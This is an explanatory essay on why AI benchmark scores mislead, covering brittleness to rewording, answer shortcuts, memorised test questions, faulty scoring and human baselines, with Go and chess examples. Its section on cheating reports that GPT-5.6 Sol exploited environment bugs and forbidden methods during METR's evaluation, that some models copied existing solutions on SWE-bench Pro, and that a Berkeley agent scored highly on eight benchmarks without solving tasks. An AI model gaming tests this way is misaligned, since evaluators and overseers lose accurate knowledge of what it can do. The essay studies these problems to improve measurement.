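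In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested models on questions that pair a short case description with medical images. They picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. With no images to read, some of the 37.7% must come from other cues or from memory of the published questions.

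The scores only partly support Gu and colleagues' description of models as changing their answers after trivial edits, such as reordering the answer options. Without images, reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. With images, as the test is meant to be taken, the score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. A reordered question is clearly equivalent to the original, so on this evidence the original order did not inflate GPT-5's score on the complete test.

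Other edits changed the difficulty. When the team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score with images rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out. The team also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%.

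In principle, changing the image should expose a model that has learned to link a familiar question with a particular answer. But Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be less clear or harder to interpret than the originals. The journal's editors presumably chose an image that showed the intended diagnosis well, while the replacement had to fit a case description written for a different image. Having clinicians answer the 40 altered questions without seeing the originals would show how much of the 30-point drop comes from the new images being harder to read.

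### Rotated chess positions

In chess, it is easier to judge whether two versions of a problem are equivalent, because the rules determine this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions and transformed copies of them. Mirroring a position from left to right leaves its value unchanged if neither side can still castle. If there are also no pawns on the board, rotating the position by 180 degrees leaves its value unchanged too, because the remaining pieces move the same way in every direction. Swapping the colours reverses the advantage.

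Each model gave its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Hu and colleagues counted a pair of evaluations as consistent if they differed by no more than 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop. After rotation, the best model was consistent on only 10.6% of 500 pairs. The models often labelled the rotated position illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

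The models evidently misread the input. They received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and the rotation put White's pieces where Black's usually appear. When Hu and colleagues described the same positions in ordinary English, the models were far more consistent, and between 54.2% and 97.4% of pairs passed.

In 223 of the rotated pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were not exactly equivalent, though the chess program Stockfish rated them within 80 centipawns of each other. The positions were also strange, because Hu and colleagues had made them by playing random moves and then deleting all the pawns. Strangeness alone does not explain the result, because the six models declined to evaluate 355 of 3,000 positions before rotation and 1,367 of 3,000 after it.

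The average gaps between models' evaluations of rotated pairs were misleading because they left out pairs where a model refused to answer or claimed a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap, at 2,531 centipawns, but its average covered 366 pairs, while DeepSeek Chat's covered only 32. GPT-5.1 looked the least stable mainly because it had given more ordinary answers that could count against it.

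The experiment shows real brittleness, but in models that were poor judges of chess positions even before any transformation. Their evaluations differed from Stockfish's by between 330 and 736 centipawns on average. Five of the six models also ran without reasoning. Hu and colleagues compared the models only with Stockfish, not with people, who would have little trouble with a rotated position on a board but might well misread it when working from the line of text.

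### How these drops compare with Go

Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 1.5 points over the 15 perturbations in Brittlebench. The Go program KataGo lost nearly all its games to the cyclic adversary while playing at superhuman strength. Even the largest losses among the language models are hard to compare with KataGo's, because Llama 3.1 8B was weak before its prompts were altered, and the models that failed on HumanEval had mostly copied misspellings into their code.

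The language models also faced a much easier test. Romanou and colleagues applied the same list of perturbations to every model, whereas the cyclic adversary had trained against KataGo itself. A user can infer from small losses on a fixed list roughly how a model will perform on average with ordinary typos and rephrasing, but little about its worst-case performance.

Most failures from rewording are also isolated. A typo that makes a model miss one question does not show how to make it miss the next, whereas the cyclic attack works in game after game. Golsefid's impossible premises come closest to a repeatable attack, since three of the four models missed more than nine in ten of them, and anyone can write more.

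Most of the language-model results also lack a human comparison like the amateurs' wins over the cyclic adversary. Part of the drop measured with typos, missing options and swapped medical images might also appear in a competent person's scores.

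## High scores earned by shortcuts, memorised answers or faulty scoring

KataGo's match record was accurate but did not reveal a weakness, because nobody had steered games towards it. Language-model benchmarks can also go wrong in another way, by giving points to a system that lacks the ability they are supposed to measure. The reported score S is then higher than the true success rate T, even without an opponent.

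A model can gain extra points from shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answer on the test but not elsewhere. It can also gain them from questions it saw in training, or from scoring that gives credit for the wrong thing.

### An argument test with telltale words

The best-measured example of a shortcut dates from 2019 and involves a benchmark called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it, and two statements, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, close to the 79.8% average for people with no training in the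 task.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that certain words gave away the answer, above all the word "not". They described each cue with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions in which the word appears in only one of the two statements. Productivity is how often that statement is the right one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity was 61% over the whole dataset. Someone who picked the statement with "not" whenever possible, and otherwise guessed, would score

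0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

On the test questions alone, coverage was 77% but productivity was only 52%, so the same rule would score about 51.5%. BERT must therefore have combined "not" with other cues. Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do" and "will not".

They then trained and tested BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to evaluate, but BERT still scored 71% in its best run. Restoring the reason raised its best score to 75%, and restoring the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This is a rough explanation, because gains from different cues may not be additive and each figure is the best of several runs.

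Their balanced test is much stronger evidence. In this dataset, the wrong statement always supports the opposite claim, so they could make a mirrored copy of each question by negating the claim and swapping the answers. If the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Suppose a model looks only at the statements and gets a fraction a of the original questions right. It will choose the same statements in the mirrored copies, so it will get a fraction 1 − a of those right. Its average over both sets is

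½ · a + ½ · (1 − a) = ½

On the balanced set, BERT scored 53% at best and averaged 50%, no better than guessing. Nearly all of its 27-point lead over chance had come from cues.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Their conclusion applies to BERT as trained on the benchmark's 1,210 training questions, and is weak evidence about what a better-trained model could learn. They also report that BERT beat chance when trained on mirrored questions, because it picked up other cues that linked the claims to the statements. Balancing the test removed the main shortcut, but a model could still learn new ones if its training data contained them.

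### Reading comprehension with a decoy sentence

A model can also rely on a shortcut that works for most of a test's questions but fails when someone adds a decoy. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied SQuAD, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a paragraph from Wikipedia. Its F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included, then

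F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway, and the added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". One of the leading models changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

Software produced the decoys by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question and adding a made-up answer. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any decoys that contradicted the true answer. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of each decoy and kept the one that lowered the score most. The average score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

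Unlike most of the rewording studies, this one also tested people. Their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because choosing the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary slips. When Jia and Liang used one decoy at random, people lost only 3.4 points and the models lost an average of 28.8. Subtracting the human loss from the models' loss, as in the previous section, gives

39.0 − 13.1 = 25.9 points with the worst decoy
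28.8 − 3.4 = 25.4 points with a random decoy

The two versions agree closely, so about 25 points of the drop reflect a weakness that the models had and people did not.

The models that fell for decoys treated sentences that shared many words as the same, even when their meanings differed. Jia and Liang call this overstability. It is the opposite of sensitivity to wording, where a model fails on a paraphrase because it doesn't recognise that the meaning is unchanged. Paraphrasing the questions would therefore not reveal overstability.

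On an ordinary SQuAD paragraph, a model can often find the answer by looking for a sentence that resembles the question. The original scores were therefore accurate for unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs. They overstated the models' ability only if readers took them as a measure of comprehension, which the benchmark was meant to test.

### Image questions without the images

The models in those two studies are long obsolete, but removing an essential part of a question still exposes shortcuts in current benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) questions about images and videos without the images or videos. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks. They often described details of the missing images as if they could see them.

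That percentage includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% on such a test with the images, and guessed at random without them, would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy while having no shortcut at all. To allow for this, let a be the accuracy with images, b the accuracy without them, and g the accuracy expected from guessing. The share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

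(b − g) / (a − g)

The table applies this formula to the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts. The value of g is 20% for questions with five answer options and 25% for questions with four. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM medical cases, and MMMU-Pro academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share of accuracy kept | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
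|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
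| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

After this correction, the models still kept between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of their above-chance accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's figures seem to conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, the images added fewer points than the model scored without them. The images added 36.7 points to its score of 32.1% on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to its score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM.

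Some of the surviving accuracy may come from legitimate medical knowledge, since a case description can make one diagnosis much more likely than the others. Some may come from memorisation, since accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without comment. Benchmark designers often use prompts that ask for a guess to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some of these questions.

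Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 74% to 77% of each benchmark. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's MicroVQA score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

The filter exaggerates the problem, because it also removes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on

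1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of them, so a test with no shortcuts would lose about half its questions. The questions that remain are also ones that all three models got wrong from the text, so the text may point towards a wrong answer. This would help explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing even when it had the images. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the three models with one another.

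They also report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. After filtering, though, the models that swapped places were only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart, or about five and ten questions.

In another experiment, they trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays from a benchmark called ReXVQA, with all the images removed. On test questions it had not trained on, the model beat every leading model they tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

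The text-only model had learned patterns in this test from half a million examples, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. Its result shows that a system can pass the test without looking at X-rays, but not that the leading models did so. A developer who reported only the score could have claimed to have built a superhuman radiology system.

### Answering without the question

Success with part of a question missing does not always mean that something is wrong. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three text benchmarks. Every model beat random guessing by a wide margin. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

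A model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone in better or worse ways. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only item associated with a drink, which requires no science. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer it correctly.

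Balepur and colleagues read the models' written reasoning to see which approach the models had used. The models sometimes used shallow tricks, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. On ARC, when a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the original's meaning 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

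A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked the reasoning in three ways and treat it as informative but weak evidence. They also can't rule out that the models remembered some of the questions, although none of the reconstructed questions matched an original word for word. Still, students with partial knowledge make similar inferences in exams, so this kind of success gives a model no special advantage over human test-takers.

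The reasoning can also help test writers fix a question. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The right answer was a car engine, and the wrong ones were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer worked.

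Removing every question that a model can guess is less reliable. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice legal exams and found that a stronger model could still guess the answers to questions that had defeated a weaker one. Another legal benchmark, LEXam, did not show this problem, which the paper attributes to how LEXam's answer options are written.

### A fresh twin for a mathematics test

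The most direct way to measure the effect of memorised test questions is to write a second test of the same kind and keep it private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems that GSM-Symbolic later altered. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

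The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI asked the writers for problems that needed the same numbers of steps as GSM8K's. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then discarded more problems so that the remaining answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

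They also checked the match in several ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two old models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both sets.

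A model's score on the new test estimates T, so the gap between its two scores estimates S − T. The largest drops were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing.

Small gaps say little about a single model. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for a model that gets about 70% right on both sets, the standard error of the gap is

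√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,205 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,319) ≈ 1.8 points

A two-point drop could easily be due to chance, but an eight-point drop is very unlikely to be. The pattern across whole model families is more convincing than most of the individual drops.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models lost so little. The models' developers may have been more careful to exclude test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The second explanation is favoured by the results for Mistral Large, which was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap, since the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If this explanation is right, contamination can be present without measurably raising the score.

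A model with a large gap could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. In another study, its score fell 20 points when researchers changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The studies used different prompts and samples, but the difference suggests that memorisation accounts for only part of the 20-point drop.

To test whether memorisation caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the text of GSM8K. For a question with c characters, divided into tokens x(1), x(2) and so on, they calculated

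(1/c) · Σ log p(x(i) given all earlier tokens)

A higher value means the model is more likely to generate the text of the question. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but there were exceptions. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b had the highest and lowest values, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K questions, and the models assigned a high probability to the test text, but they had almost no gap.

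A model can gain on a test in ways other than seeing its questions. Its developers may train it on very similar problems, or try several versions and release the one that scores best. A fresh twin of the test measures the total gain from all of these, while a search for copied questions in the training data would miss some of them.

### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

GSM1k found little inflation among the leading models of 2024. Two years later, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gave more cause for concern. It contains 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data.

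OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all been exposed to at least some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt each model repeatedly about each task, and used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts did not reveal the answers. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

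A model that can recall a fix when questioned might have solved the task without that memory, so its recall does not prove that memory raised its score. Tasks whose hidden tests require something missing from the bug report provide better evidence. In one such task, the code had to include an option called "edit_only", which the bug report did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

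GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 in one run, they would add 31/500, or 6.2 points, to its score. That is about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The 31 tasks don't show the total effect of contamination, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, and memory may also have helped with tasks that could be solved without it. OpenAI gives no estimate of the total, and nobody has made a comparable benchmark with new tasks to measure it.

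OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

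### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

A model can also get credit for work it has not done, even if the questions are new and contain no cues. This is a particular risk when the model works as an agent, running programs and editing files, because it may satisfy the automatic scoring without completing the task.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If t is a task's length and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

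P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how the cheating attempts counted:

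| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same set of attempts. The longest tasks have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%, and the test has few of them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

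Each treatment also has its own bias. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for tasks it did not do. Counting it as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Removing the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because METR could exclude only the cheating it detected.

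METR concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the result does not reflect the model alone. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Weak scoring also affects benchmarks beyond METR's tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built by Berkeley researchers got high or perfect scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows that the scoring can be exploited, but not how other models earned their published scores.

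### Flaws that lower scores

Faulty scoring can also reject correct work. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One expected a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
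- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.
- The other 7 tasks had assorted problems.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tests were more likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes could score at most 83.6%. The best published score in February 2026 was already 80.9%, which would have left little room for honest improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

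Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. The defects included tasks that nobody could solve and scoring that rejected correct solutions.

A faulty task can be hard to tell from a model's mistake, especially when the model's work also has problems. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests imagining five competent developers who are given the instructions but not the hidden tests. If they would have to guess what the tests require, the task is at fault, even if the model also made mistakes. The model is at fault if it ignores a requirement that the instructions state clearly.

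The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A good programmer who has never seen the original fix may fail a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention, while a model that remembers the fix can pass. This lowers the scores of models that haven't seen the answers and widens the lead of those that have. Published scores reflect both effects, and no one has measured which is larger.

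### Brittleness of the model and brittleness of the test

Shortcuts can involve faults in both the model and the test. SQuAD rarely included a sentence that resembled the question without answering it, so models could pass too easily by matching words. The models were also brittle, because they failed when such a sentence appeared and people mostly did not. BERT was probably brittle too, since a person who understands an argument should also be able to answer its mirrored version. However, Niven and Kao did not test people on the mirrored versions.

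The image benchmarks are a clearer case of a faulty test. A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image properly when it has one, so a correct answer without the image shows only that the question is a poor test of vision. To show that the model is brittle, a tester would have to give it images that contradict the cues in the text, and find that it fails where people answer correctly.

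A score raised by memorised answers is also a measurement error. Memorisation alone does not make a model brittle, because a model that scores lower on a newly written, matching benchmark may still handle harmless changes to the new problems.

Faulty scoring is a flaw in the test, not the model. When a model gets credit without doing the task, it exploits the benchmark, whereas in the Go experiments the model was the one being exploited. If the same trick works on many tasks, the benchmark has exploitable brittleness. The model's tendency to cheat may be a serious problem, but it is a different problem from failing at cases that people find easy. A low score also isn't evidence of brittleness in the model when hidden tests reject correct solutions.

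## When a high score supports a claim of superiority over humans

Even with new questions and sound scoring, a high score doesn't settle whether a system is better than people, because "better" could mean better on that test, in ordinary use, or against someone who has studied the system's faults. KataGo is rated far above any human in ordinary play, yet Pelrine, an amateur, could beat it with the cyclic attack. Go players and AI researchers have argued since 2023 about whether to call such a program superhuman.

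### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the match score is the same wherever that knowledge came from. Pelrine beat the program within the rules and without help during play, so the program is not better than every human.

A reader called this misleading. Pelrine carried out the winning attack, but a computer had found it in a training run that used up to 14% as much computing as KataGo's own.

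The essay's author replied that anyone due to play Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a refutation of one of his favourite openings, they would play it, and the win would still be theirs. The reader then imagined a challenger who trained an attack by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times, and thought it "pretty borderline" whether a win would count as beating him.

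The author's answer is the best argument on that side. A computer that supplies moves during the game is itself playing, but one that helps only beforehand has to supply something a person can remember and apply in new positions, because nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines. When a human trainer teaches such things, people call them tactics or strategy, and the pupil still has to use them well. The author accepted, however, that if the computer discovered that two odd opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them would not count as beating him at chess. The cyclic attack is very different, since Pelrine had to carry it out in a new position each time.

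The best case for the other side rests on ordinary play and doesn't depend on who gets the credit. Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman in the title of their paper on how to beat it, because they use the word for strength in ordinary play. People had used the program for about three years without finding the attack. Without the attack, even the best players have little hope in an even game, and Chosun Online (2026) reports that no professional now expects to beat AI.

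KataGo also couldn't learn from its losses. One commenter expected that if Carlsen kept playing the refuted opening, he would have a reply ready. A professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for the next one, while a released KataGo network keeps repeating the mistake. This helps explain why the attack works so reliably, but it's a weak excuse, because people use the fixed network.

The two sides are talking about different quantities. Let v(π, σ) be the program's expected result against a person who uses strategy σ, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. Let D(σ) be the probability that a top player uses σ in ordinary play, and let H be the set of strategies that some person can learn to carry out. The two claims are then

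Better than people in ordinary play: Σ D(σ) · v(π, σ) > ½

Better than any person, however prepared: min over σ in H of v(π, σ) > ½

The evidence supports the first claim for KataGo and contradicts the second. Neither formula accounts for how hard it is to find σ. That difficulty affects how likely an opponent is to use the strategy, and it protected KataGo well until the team published its games. Now a person can copy the attack without training anything. "Superhuman in ordinary play" is accurate for KataGo, but "superhuman" alone can lead readers to assume the second claim as well.

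### What Shin Jin-seo's match measured

In July 2026, Shin beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using any known exploit. He resigned the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the program could examine 26,000 variations within its 20-second time limit. If a variation means a visit, that is about 50 times as much search as Wang and colleagues assumed when they estimated an older network's rating at 4,500.

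Press accounts of the games describe strong, conventional Go. In the second game, KataGo played one of the long opening sequences that players have adopted from AI since AlphaGo. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He had planned to avoid fighting, but his 102nd move cut a large group of White's stones in two, and the resulting fight secured his lead. In the third game he concentrated on territory. The Korea Times reports that an AI analysis put his chance of winning above 95% throughout.

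A handicap match gives some idea of the program's lead in points, which a win rate does not. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished the second game 4.5 ahead, so KataGo made up about 14 points. In the third game it made up about 7. These figures are rough because a player who is ahead often gives up points to keep the position simple.

A lead of this size is compatible with winning nearly every even game. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that KataGo gains an average of 12 points on Shin over a game, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the gains follow a normal distribution. In an even game, KataGo wins if it gains more than 0 points, and with two stones it must gain more than 18.5:

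P(gain > 0) = P(Z > −2) ≈ 98%

P(gain > 18.5) = P(Z > 1.08) ≈ 14%

The same program would then win 98% of even games, about what the older ratings predict, and lose 86% of games at two stones.

Three games can't fix the real numbers. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for two wins in three games runs from 9% to 99%. Still, the result counts heavily against the analysts who thought Shin might need six stones, since a player who needed six would have almost no chance with two. Shin himself had put his chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online. If he meant each game separately, his chance of winning at least two of three was only

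3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 2.8%

so he had probably underestimated himself.

The match may also understate KataGo's lead. Its search models the opponent as evaluating positions the way KataGo does, so it gives little weight to risky moves that only a human would answer wrongly. A person who gives a handicap usually looks for such moves. Shin said after the match that the program doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

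Experts had expected more from KataGo partly because of comparisons between programs. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of ten years ago would need three stones to play KataGo evenly. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so if handicaps added up, a top human would need more than three. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, suggested that humans have improved by training with AI, and that even three stones would otherwise have been difficult. It's also possible that a gap between two programs doesn't carry over to play against people.

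None of this bears on whether KataGo is exploitable. With an 18.5-point head start, a perfect Black player would almost certainly beat a perfect White player, so the value of the game for White, v*, is 0. White's guaranteed result can't fall below 0 either, and exploitability is the gap between the two:

E(π) = 0 − 0 = 0

for every possible White player, good or bad. KataGo could have lost all three games without having any weakness. Had it won all three, it could still have been open to the cyclic attack, which Shin apparently did not try.

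In Pelrine's nine-stone game, by contrast, the program had the extra stones. Its v* was almost certainly 1, but it still lost. An opponent who could beat the program from that position every time would show that its exploitability was 1, the maximum.

### How a rating can turn a beginner into a professional

By the usual arithmetic of ratings, the cyclic adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo would place it among the world's 250 best players. Solving the Elo formula for the gap between two players when the weaker one wins a fraction p of the games gives

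d = 400 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p) = 400 · log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 576

The top-ranked human was rated 3,828 at the time, so a player 576 points below him would be rated about 3,252. The adversary's 3.5% win rate comes from only 5 wins in 142 games, so the true rate could be from about 1.2% to 8%. That range corresponds to ratings between about 3,050 and 3,400, and even 3,050 is roughly the level of the world's top 500.

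The calculation cautiously treats ELF OpenGo as no stronger than the best human. The adversary's games against KataGo imply a rating above 5,100 instead, more than 1,800 points higher, although it plays like a beginner.

The figures conflict because Elo ratings assume that strength lies on a single line, with one number, r, for each player. Write L(A, B) for the gap that A's results against B imply:

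L(A, B) = 400 · log₁₀(A's win rate / B's win rate) = r(A) − r(B)

For any three players, the gaps around the circle must then cancel:

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo gives a gap of 623 points. Suppose that KataGo beats a certain amateur in 99% of games, and that the amateur beats the adversary in 99%. Each of these results gives a gap of 798 points, and the sum is

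623 + 798 + 798 = 2,219

instead of 0. The ratings that come closest, in the sense of least squares, put KataGo at +58, the amateur at 0 and the adversary at −58. Three players who almost always beat or lose to one another would look nearly equal, and KataGo would be a 66% favourite over the opponent that beats it 97.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that real-world games become more transitive as players become more skilled, so rock-paper-scissors cycles are mainly a problem among weak players. This gave researchers some reason to expect that a highly rated Go program wouldn't lose to a weak player. The adversary's wins show that a high rating offers no guarantee against a specialist from outside the group of strong players. But because the adversary is weak by every ordinary standard, its wins don't show that ratings fail among strong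 players who are all trying to play well.

### Which people set the human score

Language-model benchmarks also place people and machines on a single scale, usually by reporting one "human baseline" next to the models' scores. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers obtained these baselines for natural language understanding (NLU). At the time, the best systems had beaten the human score on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE.

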